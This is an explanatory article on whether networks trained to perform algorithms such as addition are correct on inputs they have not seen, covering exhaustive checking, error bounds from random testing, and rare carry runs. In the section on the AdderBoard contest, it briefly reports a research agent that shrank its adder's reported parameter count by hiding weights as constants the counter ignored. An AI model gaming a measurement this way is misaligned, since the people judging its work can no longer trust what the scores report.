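# Do neural networks that learn algorithms from examples work on inputs they have not seen, and how does sampling affect this?

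## What does it mean for a neural network to learn an algorithm from examples?

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns every input of some kind into the right output. In long addition, for example, the same few steps give the sum of any two whole numbers, however long. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers until the function's outputs match known answers. Researchers have trained networks to add numbers, reverse strings of symbols and find shortest paths through mazes. They supply inputs paired with correct outputs, rather than writing the procedure into the network, and then check whether the network also gives correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data.

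*Learning Algorithms from Data* (Zaremba, 2016) defines an algorithm as any function that a short program can express. Addition fits this definition, but a table of users and their passwords does not, because no short program can reproduce it. Unlike in a task such as translation, the correct function for addition is known, so researchers can check any answer and find out whether a network has learned the rule or stored many examples.

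The target function assigns each input its correct output. The domain is the set of all inputs for which the algorithm should give a correct answer. The training distribution is the rule for drawing training inputs, and it determines how often each kind of input appears. The held-out test set is a set of inputs kept out of training and used afterwards to measure accuracy.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, began with a typical experiment. They trained a 14-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 2 million additions of numbers with 1 to 16 digits. A program picked the lengths at random, then the numbers, and computed the sums. Over 10,000 steps, the training procedure compared the network's prediction for each character of the answer with the correct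 character and adjusted the weights to make the correct one more likely. There are about 10³² pairs of numbers with up to 16 digits, so the examples cover roughly one pair in 5 × 10²⁵ and leave open what the network computes on the rest.

### Long addition and its carries

In long addition, we write one number above the other and add the columns from right to left. For 457 + 368, the units column is 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. The tens column is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 825. In general, if a column has digits a and b and an incoming carry c (0 or 1), we write the last digit of a + b + c, then carry 1 if the sum is at least 10 and 0 otherwise.

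A column's effect on a carry depends only on the sum of its two digits, a + b, and *Rational Transductors* (2026) lists the cases. If the sum is more than 9, the column generates a carry whether or not one comes in. If it is less than 9, the column stops any incoming carry. If it is exactly 9, the column passes the incoming carry on unchanged. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 generate a carry, 45 stop one and 10 pass it on.

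Those ten pairs cause much of the difficulty. For example, 5,555 + 4,444 is 9,999, but 5,555 + 4,445 is 10,000. Every digit of the answer changes because the units column generates a carry and the other three columns pass it on. A carry that passes through several columns is called a carry run. A network that writes its answer in the usual order must produce the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on the last digits of both numbers. In the experiment above, Lee and colleagues wrote the numbers backwards, units first, which makes the task much easier for a transformer.

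Papailiopoulos, who runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers, splits addition into lining up the matching digits, adding each pair, and moving carries across columns. A network can do some of these steps correctly and fail at others. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were wrong carries at columns that summed to 9 or 10, while most of GPT-5's came from misaligning the digits.

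### Unseen inputs are not all alike

Suppose a network is trained to add using a few million random pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999. Most of the pairs missing from its training data resemble pairs that are in it. For example, the training data probably did not include 4,081,337,926 + 7,350,218,644, but it did include more than a thousand other sums with carries in the same columns.

Some pairs missing from the training examples lie in the same range as the examples but have a structure that random drawing almost never produces. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, the units column carries and the digits in each of the other nine columns add up to exactly 9, which happens about once in two billion random pairs. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes tests of this sort for networks trained on random numbers up to 999: sums in which every column carries as much as it can, sums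 of closely related numbers, and sums that land near a digit boundary.

A network can also be tested on numbers longer than any in training. Getting these right is called length generalisation. It demands more than the other cases because the network has to handle positions that no training example contained. A good score on ordinary pairs doesn't show how well the network handles carry runs or longer numbers, so these need separate experiments.

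### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the network's answer to input x is wrong in any symbol, and 0 if it is entirely right. Let μ(x) be the probability of drawing x. The standard theory of machine learning, statistical learning, judges a network by its average loss:

average loss = Σₓ μ(x) · ℓ(x)

This is the long-run share of wrong answers if inputs keep coming from the distribution μ. For algorithms, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue for a different standard, the worst-case loss:

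worst-case loss = supₓ ℓ(x)

Here sup, the supremum, is the largest value that ℓ takes anywhere in the domain. The original formula by György and colleagues also allows for inputs with several acceptable answers, which sums don't have. The worst-case loss is 0 if every answer in the domain is right, which is called exact correctness. A single counterexample, an input on which the trained network gives a wrong answer, raises it to 1. György and colleagues note that the worst-case loss equals the average loss under the least favourable distribution of inputs. This is because a distribution can have all its weight on the counterexample.

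A rule can be right on nearly all random inputs and still have a worst-case loss of 1. For example, a rule might add ten-digit numbers but work out the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right. It goes wrong only when three neighbouring columns each sum to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them, which happens in about 0.3% of random pairs. The rule would pass the main test in Papailiopoulos's contest, which requires 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs, though the contest's checking script also runs ten edge cases that include the longest carry runs. A rule like this, which does well on the training distribution without being the intended algorithm, is called a shortcut.

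The average is a sensible standard when someone knows which inputs will come up. If long carry runs never occur in use, failing on them does no harm. The argument for the worst-case standard applies when nobody can predict the inputs, as is usual for a general-purpose procedure such as addition. György and colleagues support this standard with lower bounds on the number of examples it requires.

### Right digits and right answers

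Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per answer or per symbol. Whole-answer accuracy, or exact match, is the share of inputs for which every output symbol is right. Per-symbol accuracy scores each symbol separately and is nearly always higher. If a network gets each digit right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, an eleven-digit answer is entirely right with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 57%. If the errors are not independent, the share of entirely right answers can range from 45%, when no answer has more than one wrong digit, to 95%, when every wrong answer has all eleven digits wrong.

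Bie and colleagues found that their language models' carry mistakes at columns summing to 9 or 10 behaved largely as if they were independent. With n such columns and a chance p of error at each, the chance of getting them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the numbers get longer. A useless answer can also have a high per-symbol score. In an example from *Number Cookbook* (2024), an output of 425.925535321 where the correct answer is 31415.92653582 gets 62% of its digits right but is too small by a factor of more than 70.

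In *Learning to Execute*, one of the best-known early results, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM, a network that reads its input one character at a time and keeps a running memory. They reported 99% accuracy on sums of two nine-digit numbers. The test sums were separate from the training sums but came from the same distribution. They measured accuracy per character and gave the network the correct earlier digits before each prediction (teacher forcing), so one mistake could not cause others.

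The two researchers wrote that perfect addition requires carrying, but that a network can add imperfectly in many ways. It could add column by column and ignore carries, or it could memorise the sums of all two-digit numbers and treat a long addition as a row of short ones. They did not know how far their network relied on memorisation, and they could not tell because their training and test data came from the same distribution.

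A little probability shows what these rules earn on random pairs of ten-digit numbers, counting the last ten digits of the answer:

| Rule | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Add each column, ignore carries | 56% | 0.5% |
| Memorised two-digit sums, no carry between blocks | 78% | 6.5% |
| Carry worked out from three columns only | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| Long addition | 100% | 100% |

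Neither of the rules in the 2014 caveat could have produced 99% by itself, so the LSTM must have learned something about carries. But a stronger version of the caveat still applies, because shortcuts that handle carries only a few columns deep could easily score 99%.

### Why the examples cannot settle it

More data of the same kind would show that some of these rules are wrong, but the same problem arises whenever the training data leaves out some inputs. If k inputs are left out and m outputs are possible, each of those inputs can go with any of the m outputs, so mᵏ different functions agree with all the data, and only one of them is the target. For example, single-digit addition has 100 pairs and 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. If ten pairs are left out, 19¹⁰ functions, about six trillion, fit the other ninety.

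For any unseen input, each of the m outputs appears in 1/m of those functions. If every function is equally likely to be the target, no learner can expect to be right on more than 1/m of the unseen inputs, which is the success rate of blind guessing. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states a version that holds for any learning algorithm and any training set.

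Trained networks often do far better than guessing on inputs they have not seen, so their training must favour some functions over others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this preference using functions that take seven bits and return one, which are small enough to analyse. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) that fit. A learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better when the target function was simple, meaning that a compression method could describe its list of outputs briefly, and poorly when it was very complex. Starting from larger random weights weakened the bias towards simple functions and worsened results on simple targets.

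That may help networks learn algorithms, which have short programs by definition, but in the same experiment the function that the strongly biased networks reached most often was typically simpler than the target. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point theoretically in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. If the target is short, a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will, given enough examples, have a low average loss on the training distribution. But two rules can both fit the data, have much the same guarantee and disagree elsewhere, and the shorter one may be the shortcut. In one of their examples, a model learns to copy an intermediate value that happens to equal the final answer throughout training.

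In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) are more sceptical still. They argue that classical theory has theorems linking a limited class of models to good generalisation, whereas no such theorem supports newer explanations, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual trained network. Part of this objection does not apply to addition, because we know a short program for it exists. It is much less clear that gradient training ranks functions even roughly by program length.

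### The hope of exact learning

There is still a good argument for the optimistic view. A simple algorithm has a definite output for every possible input. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) wrote that, given enough examples from a reasonable distribution, a sufficiently good learning method should be able to infer the "true" algorithm, which is correct on all inputs and not only typical ones. The Neural GPU, a 2015 design, gave this view some support because it could multiply numbers far longer than those in its training data. In his 2016 thesis, Zaremba accordingly defined success in learned addition as correctness on inputs that the training distribution could never produce.

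No method can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone, even with an endless supply of them. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trace this limit to a 1967 theorem by Gold. The theorem concerns all computable functions at once, so it does not rule out success on addition. Papazov and colleagues avoided the limit by training small networks on step-by-step records of what a hand-written procedure reads, writes and does next. They extracted discrete machines from the trained networks and proved that these machines correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. The proof needs further assumptions to cover the networks themselves, and the researchers support those assumptions with experiments.

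## When can every possible input be checked?

When a domain is finite, researchers can establish that a trained network is exactly correct by running it on every input and comparing each answer with the right one. This requires no theory of generalisation, and the result holds regardless of how the network was trained or how many failed attempts came before it. An ordinary test set becomes less reliable when researchers use it to choose between networks, because the chosen network may have scored well by chance on those particular inputs. Checking every input avoids this problem because the domain has no untested inputs on which the network could fail.

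This method is exhaustive enumeration, and its main obstacle is the length of the list.

### How fast the list grows

An n-bit number is a whole number written with n binary digits, so 4-bit numbers run from 0 to 15. Two n-digit numbers in base b form b²ⁿ pairs. At one million pairs a second, a full check takes this long:

| Numbers in each pair | Pairs | Time for a full check |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 256 | 0.0003 seconds |
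| 8-bit | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 3-digit decimal | 1 million | 1 second |
| 16-bit | about 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 5-digit decimal | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 32-bit | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| 10-digit decimal | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |

Adding one bit to each number multiplies the pairs to check by 4, and adding one decimal digit multiplies them by 100. Doubling the number of digits squares the number of pairs, so going from 16 to 32 bits raises the checking time from 72 minutes to 585,000 years. A million processors in parallel would finish the ten-digit list in about three years, but three more digits would bring the time back up to about three million years. The checker also can't skip half the pairs by treating 17 + 25 and 25 + 17 as the same test, because a network can get one right and the other wrong.

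A small network can realistically process one million inputs a second. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) studied networks that replace a large lookup table in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Because sensor readings can take any value, they rounded each reading to the nearest value in the table, which left 860,672 possible inputs. A single processor core ran a network with five layers of 50 units on all of them in 0.384 seconds, and one with seven layers of 100 units in 0.866 seconds. Bigger networks run more slowly, so they would take longer than the times above.

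Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described the same problem for a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in tens of microseconds. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years, and even at one million a second it would take about 570. He warned that testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical multiplications, and concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure.

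A model's structure can make it possible to check every input without running each one. In *Beyond Ground States*, Feng, Fan and Chen (2026) fitted adders of up to 32 bits. Each adder is a formula rather than an ordinary neural network. It assigns an energy to every combination of input and output bits, and fitting adjusts it so that correct sums have the lowest energy. The researchers fitted the 6-bit and 8-bit adders on every case and the wider ones on a random sample. The formula's terms are local to the columns of the sum, so they can check it column by column, tracking only the carry between columns. They report an exact audit over all cases for every finished adder. No such structure is known for most trained networks, so the only complete check available is to run the network on every input.

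### Training on the whole list

When researchers can list every possible input, they train the network on all of them, split them between training and testing, or train on a sample and then test on the full list.

Training on every possible input leaves nothing unseen within the domain. A perfect score shows that the network can represent the function and that training can find it, but it isn't evidence of generalisation. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, chose this method because they only wanted to know what small networks can compute. They took every possible wiring of three or four units (64 and 4,096 wirings) and every function that turns three or four bits into one (256 and 65,536 functions). They trained each wiring on each function's full truth table, which lists the output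 for all 8 or 16 inputs, from ten random starting points. A wiring passed only if at least one of the ten runs got every row right. Most four-unit wirings computed few functions perfectly but reached high accuracy on most functions. One wrong answer in 16 still gives 94% accuracy.

A network can be trained on every possible input and still get some wrong. Jia and Rinard trained two networks on the full lookup table, but the networks' best-scoring action matched the table's on only 96.87% and 98.54% of entries. Part of the mismatch may arise because the networks were trained to predict a numerical score for each action rather than to choose the best one. Feng and colleagues had the same problem with a 4-bit multiplier. When they fitted the energy formula without further constraints, its lowest-energy states were wrong for 21 of the 90 possible products. They then required the fit to give every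 correct state a lower energy than every incorrect one.

One advantage of training on every short input is that any later test must use longer ones. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, trained small recurrent networks on all pairs of three-digit numbers in bases 3, 4 and 5 (729, 4,096 and 15,625 pairs), then tested them on numbers of up to ten digits. The experiment in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) also trained on complete sets of short inputs, starting with all 256 sums of two 4-bit numbers and then cutting the data to the 64 sums of 3-bit numbers and the 16 sums of 2-bit numbers.

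### Dividing the list

If all possible inputs can be listed, researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. A network that gets every answer right in both parts is correct on the whole domain, and it must have computed the test answers without having seen them in training. Experiments on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, usually split the inputs this way.

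*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) describes an extreme version of the split. The task is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. TabPFN-v2 is a transformer pre-trained to make predictions from small tables. Here, the tables listed every string of a given length, from 8 rows for three bits to 1,024 rows for ten. The experimenters held out one row, fitted the model on some or all of the others, tested it on the held-out row, and repeated this for every row. With only 127 of the 1,024 rows used for fitting, accuracy was above 99%. That is impressive for parity, because changing any bit reverses the answer. However, the score is an average over 1,024 separately fitted predictors, each tested on one row, so it doesn't show that any one of them was right on 99% of the table, let alone all of it.

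### Training on a sample and checking everything

Testing every possible input is the most useful way to find out whether a network that learned from a sample answers all of them correctly. It measures the network's accuracy exactly, whereas a random test set only estimates it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible input sequences, and each network trained on 384,000 random ones, less than 2.5% of the total. When tested on every sequence, the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, which means roughly 13,000 wrong answers per network.

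The researchers could feasibly check every input only for sequences of up to four numbers, because each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. They estimated that a full check at length 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3, so they looked for proofs that required less computation than checking every input.

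### A counting program with no label for seven

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, looked for errors in networks that had perfect test scores. A transformer program is a restricted kind of transformer that researchers can convert into readable Python code after training. Early in training, each part of the network blends several options, such as different values it could read. The blend gradually narrows to a single option. The three researchers trained 2,160 of these networks, one for each combination of nine tasks, 48 sizes and five random starting points, or seeds.

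One of the tasks, called histogram, is to replace each value in a sequence with the number of times it occurs. For 1, 5, 1, 2 the answer is 2, 1, 2, 1. The possible inputs are all sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. The selected network got every position right in every sequence of its random test set. The researchers then encoded the network and the task as logical conditions and used a solver, a program that searches for an input meeting such conditions, to look for a sequence the network got wrong. It found a sequence of seven 4s. The correct answer is seven at every position, but the network gave six.

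The extracted code showed why. The program correctly counted seven 4s, but its last step had to pick an answer label from the training data. Those labels ran only from one to six because no training example contained the same value seven times. This is unsurprising, since seven random values from six symbols all match once in 46,656 draws on average, and the researchers typically asked for 20,000 examples across all lengths.

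A solver that finds one wrong answer does not show how many there are, so the researchers ran a second network of the same size, trained from a different seed, on all 335,922 inputs in the domain. It got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000. It failed on all six inputs in which a value appeared seven times, and on 36 of the 216 in which the most common value appeared six times. The missing label cannot explain those 36 errors, because the label six existed. A more likely cause is that such large counts were very rare in training.

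The researchers therefore built 45% of the training examples to contain large counts. In 60% of these, every value was the same, and in the rest, one value filled at least half of the positions. They then retrained the whole network from five seeds. All five networks gave the right answer on every one of the 335,922 inputs in the stated domain, so training on well-chosen examples did produce exact correctness on this task.

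### Repairs that did not work

Sorting was much harder to fix. Here the domain was all 19,530 sequences of one to six values from five symbols. The first sorting network also scored 100% on random tests, but it turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke tried several mixtures of training data and counted the errors over the whole domain each time:

| Training data for sorting | Wrong answers, by seed |
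|---|---|
| Ordinary random examples | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 |
| 45% examples with large counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 |
| Distinct ordinary examples plus 30% hard ones | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 |
| Distinct ordinary examples plus 50% hard ones | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 |

The fix that had worked for histogram eliminated errors on the inputs it targeted, sequences of six identical values, but increased the total number of errors. The researchers' analysis suggested that repeated hard examples had replaced distinct ordinary ones in the training set. When they kept the ordinary examples and added hard ones at 30%, one seed in five passed the full check. At 50% none did, and the seed that had been perfect made 14 errors. That one success came out of about 30 exploratory runs. The network is correct on all 19,530 inputs, but the training method does not reliably produce others like it.

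The networks for most of the other tasks kept making errors. One that reversed sequences with 99.79% accuracy turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Networks for two bracket-matching tasks reached 98.60% and 96.50% accuracy, but made errors even at the length used in training. Frequency ranking requires listing the distinct values from most to least common. Whole-answer accuracy on this task went from 16.45% to 57.60% after the researchers added data with more ties and enlarged the network, although they also changed the test set. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the original program gave 4, 4, 1 and the retrained one gave 4, 1, 1. Both programs counted correctly, but a correct count then shifted the final scores towards a wrong value.

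Accuracy on adding one-digit and two-digit numbers rose from 2.73% to 76.30% after the researchers rebalanced the lengths of the numbers and enlarged the network. The improved version still dropped the carry in 19 + 22 and answered 31. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this, because there are only about 10,000 pairs of such numbers and the researchers asked for 50,000 examples with repeats allowed, so most pairs probably appeared in the training data. A version that also marked each digit's place with a letter reached 84.22%, but answered 107 for 9 + 99.

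### Solvers and direct enumeration

A solver can rule out many inputs together, but it was slower than trying every input on double histogram, a harder relative of the counting task. The double histogram task is to report, for each position, how many distinct values occur as often as the value there. At length seven, which means a start marker and six values, the solver took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to cover 46,656 inputs, equivalent to about eight a second. At length eight it had not finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program directly on all 279,936 inputs and found no errors. This check did not cover the longer sequences in the training data, which had eight values as well as the start marker.

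Jia and Rinard had a similar experience with ReluVal, a program that analyses a network's internal computation. ReluVal took 171 seconds to check one safety rule on their larger network, while running the network on the entire table took less than a second. The comparison somewhat favours enumeration, because ReluVal covers every sensor reading in a range and enumeration covers only the rounded ones. On the smaller network, ReluVal took 0.6 seconds. A solver's running time depends heavily on the network, while enumeration time is easy to predict from the size of the list.

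Either kind of check applies only to the version of the network that was checked. Partway through training, while its parts were still blending options, one of the addition networks in the transformer program study got 90.50% of answers entirely right. The Python program extracted from it at that point got 14.16% right. The perfect results for histogram and sorting came from the neural networks after their choices had become discrete, and the researchers did not run the extracted code on the same lists. Jia and Rinard recommend enumerating on the software and hardware that will run the network, since small rounding differences can change an answer.

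### Adders on a grid of cells

Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, checked adders on every possible input using a very different design, the neural cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states with the same small learned rule, which takes in only a 7 × 7 patch of neighbouring cells. A disc of cells represents each bit. The inputs are on the left of the grid and the outputs are on the right, so information has to cross the grid step by step. In training, the grid ran for 64 to 128 steps.

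The arrangement of the inputs made a large difference. When the two numbers were in adjacent columns, all ten 4-bit adders and all ten 8-bit adders reached 100% accuracy on random inputs. When both were in a single column, the 4-bit adders needed 2.6 times as much training, and none of the ten 8-bit adders reached that accuracy within 20,000 training steps.

Zhechev and Walas then retrained 15 adders with the same code and tested them on every pair of numbers. Thirteen were 4-bit adders, ten with two columns and three with one. Eleven of these were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two each failed on one pair. Of the two 8-bit adders, one failed on 7 of the 65,536 pairs and the other on 6, so both were 99.99% accurate. In these adders, each cell randomly skips about half of its updates. If that randomness stays on after training, as it does in the standard version, an adder could get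 a pair right on one run and wrong on another.

Correctness also depended on the number of steps. Requiring the answer to be right at every step from 64 to 128 added only three failing 8-bit pairs, but many answers became wrong beyond the trained range of steps. In three of the four adders that were run for longer, between 2% and 69% of the answers were still right at step 256, and the fourth kept about half of its answers right until step 1,024. The adders reach the sum and then drift away from it, so a claim of exact correctness has to specify the number of steps as well as the range of inputs.

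Zhechev and Walas also trained adders on numbers of two to six bits and tested them on wider ones, up to eight bits. The grid stayed the same size, and the extra bits went into positions that had been empty during training. Adders trained on three or more bits got at least 98% of output bits right at every width, while those trained on two bits got worse as the numbers got wider. They suggest this is because three bits is the smallest width with a middle column, which a carry has to pass through, but they did not test this explanation. The 98% is a per-bit score on random inputs, so as few as 82% of whole 8-bit sums could be correct. This is a much weaker result than the complete checks at the trained widths.

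There is good evidence that these adders carry. Each extra column in a carry run delayed the answer by about 3.5 steps, as if the carry were moving one column at a time. When the researchers switched off one hidden channel in an 8-bit adder, it still got 90% of the sums without a carry right, though they had only ten such sums to test, and 18% of the sums with a carry run of three or more bits. But the complete check found a few wrong answers in each 8-bit adder, so a network can follow a recognisable version of the algorithm without being exactly correct.

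### Inputs outside the list

A complete check doesn't show whether a network is right on inputs outside the list. The five retrained histogram networks were right on all 335,922 sequences of up to seven values, but their training data contained no count above seven, so they have no label for eight. They would fail on eight copies of 4, just as the first network failed on seven copies.

Dawes and colleagues give a mathematical example of a rule that works for numbers up to a certain length and then fails. They studied alternative ways of carrying, in which the amount carried depends on the pair of digits. In base 4, one such rule gives a consistent form of addition for all two-digit numbers. It fails with three digits because (1 + 2) + 3 and 1 + (2 + 3) give different results. They point out that a network might learn such a rule if its training data stopped at two digits.

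Many rules fit the same finite list, and they compare this problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. They reply that the axioms behind ordinary place-value arithmetic determine how to continue the list, though they grant that stating the axioms makes the assumption explicit without necessarily solving the puzzle. A network trained only on examples never receives those axioms.

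## What does a perfect score on a random test set show?

When there are too many possible inputs to check, researchers usually run the network on a random sample and count the wrong answers. If there are none, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the network's error rate, but the network may still fail on inputs outside the sample.

### The 3/n bound

Let e be the network's true error rate, the probability that it gets a random input from the test distribution wrong. It gets one such input right with probability 1 − e, and n independent ones right with probability

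(1 − e)ⁿ

This falls as e rises, and it reaches 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a network makes no errors in n random tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a network with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

The 95% applies to a single network. A researcher who picks the best of k networks is more likely to see a lucky perfect score. Dividing the 5% by k allows for this and changes the limit to ln(20k)/n. With 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03% for a single network and 0.1% for the best of 1,000.

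The formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so a larger domain doesn't require more random tests to reach the same limit. Ten thousand tests without an error give the same limit for three-digit addition, with a million pairs, as for ten-digit addition, with 10²⁰. But the limit applies to the share of wrong answers, and the same share of a larger domain is a larger number of wrong answers. To rule out even one wrong pair among N with 95% confidence, a tester who draws with repeats needs about 3N tests, three times as many as testing every pair once.

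The limit also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A network that is wrong on 0.03% of uniformly random pairs might still be wrong on half of the pairs that a particular user types in.

### A contest for the smallest adder

Many entries in AdderBoard, the contest Papailiopoulos runs for small addition networks, have perfect scores. The contest began when he gave two AI coding agents the same prompt, to train the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other entrants soon made much smaller networks. The contest lists trained networks separately from those whose weights people or AI agents worked out directly. In April 2026 the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and the smallest on the other list had 10, both with 100% accuracy. Eight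 of the 19 trained entries had that score.

Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, trained an even smaller network, with 57 parameters, using extra examples with long carries. It got all 10,010 test problems right. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that designed a 5-parameter adder in eight minutes. In its next session, the agent lowered the count to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the code, which the counting program did not include. This changed the network's reported size but none of its answers, so an accuracy test could not have detected it.

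If a network makes no errors on the 10,000 random pairs, its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The domain has 10²⁰ pairs, so the network could be wrong on up to 3 × 10¹⁶ of them. Ganesan's adder passed with three different random seeds. If these gave three independent samples, the limit drops to 0.01%, or 10¹⁶ pairs. The contest requires only 99% accuracy on the random pairs, and a network that is wrong on exactly 1% of all pairs, or 10¹⁸ of them, has about an even chance of reaching that.

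An imperfect score on a large test can be better evidence than a perfect score on a smaller one. A 311-parameter network appears on the list with 99.999% accuracy, which must come from more than 10,000 tests, since one error in 10,000 would give 99.99%. One error in 100,000 tests puts the error rate below about 0.005% with 95% confidence, a sixth of the limit from 10,000 tests with no errors.

The contest also draws its pairs using a fixed, public seed, 2025, so anyone can generate the same 10,000 pairs while developing a network. This makes entries easy to check, but the 3/n bound assumes that the test pairs did not influence the network or the choice of version to submit. Using a new seed for each final check would restore that assumption.

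### Carry runs that random pairs miss

A network with a perfect score on a fresh sample can still get other inputs wrong, and those inputs need not be spread evenly over the domain. They could all involve long carry runs, which uniform sampling rarely produces.

In a random pair, a column starts a carry with probability 0.45 and passes one on with probability 0.1. Consider a carry that starts in one column and passes through at least six more. It needs six columns to the left of its starting point, so in a ten-digit sum it can start only in one of the last four columns. These four cases cannot overlap, because a column that starts a carry doesn't sum to 9 and so can't also be one of the six that pass a carry on. The probability is therefore

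4 × 0.45 × 0.1⁶ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶

or 1.8 pairs per million. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Further columns the carry passes through | Random pairs per million | Pairs in the domain | Chance that 10,000 random pairs include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 3,150 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | practically 0 |
| at least 4 | 270 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 6.7% |
| at least 5 | 22.5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 80% |
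| at least 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 98% |
| at least 7 | 0.135 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 99.9% |
| all 9 | 0.00045 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 99.9996% |

Suppose a network fails whenever a carry passes through six or more further columns, and is right on everything else. It is wrong on 180 trillion pairs, but it still gets a perfect score on the random part of the test 98% of the time. A tester would need about 1.7 million random pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one it gets wrong. If the network failed only when a carry passes through all nine remaining columns, the tester would need nearly seven billion pairs for the same chance.

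Trained networks do fail in the way this calculation assumes. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers. Its average loss was low, and it could handle 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one further column, but not reliably 445 + 555, where it passes through two. They traced the failure to the network's design, in which each middle digit of the answer depended only on its own column and the two to its right. A carry passes through two or more further columns in 1.35% of random five-digit pairs, which fits the roughly 99% accuracy that two members of the same group later reported for this network.

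At five digits, a random test of ordinary size reveals the problem, because 10,000 pairs would include about 135 such carries. A random test is more likely to miss the same kind of limit if it occurs a few columns further out.

### What the ten edge cases add

AdderBoard's ten edge cases include the longest possible carry runs, so a network that fails on every long carry run will get some of them wrong. A score of 10,010 out of 10,010 therefore rules out such a network, even though the 10,000 random cases alone almost certainly would not.

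Suppose we think a network is equally likely to be exactly correct or to fail whenever a carry passes through six or more further columns. If it makes no errors on 10,000 random tests, the probability that it is correct rises only from 50% to 50.5%. One correct answer on an example chosen to have the longest possible carry run raises it to 100%, because a network that fails on long carries would get that example wrong.

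However, the edge cases only rule out failures that someone thought of. The ten problems include at most ten of the 45 billion pairs in which a carry starts in the units and passes through all nine other columns. A network could get 9,999,999,999 + 1 right, which is easy to recognise by its nines, and still get 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445 wrong. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to the remaining pairs either, because the ten problems are not a random sample.

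A tester can get both advantages by sampling at random from the difficult category. If a network gets 10,000 random pairs right, all with carries through six or more further columns, then with 95% confidence its error rate on such pairs is below 0.03%. That means it gets at most about 54 billion of them wrong, instead of 180 trillion. The same bound applies to any distribution a program can sample from, but the tester has to decide which distributions matter.

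The passing mark also matters. The investment firm Paradigm ran a similar contest with the same mix of problems. *About the Addition Competition* gives its qualifying score as 9,900 right answers out of 10,010, so a network could fail all ten edge cases and 100 random pairs and still qualify.

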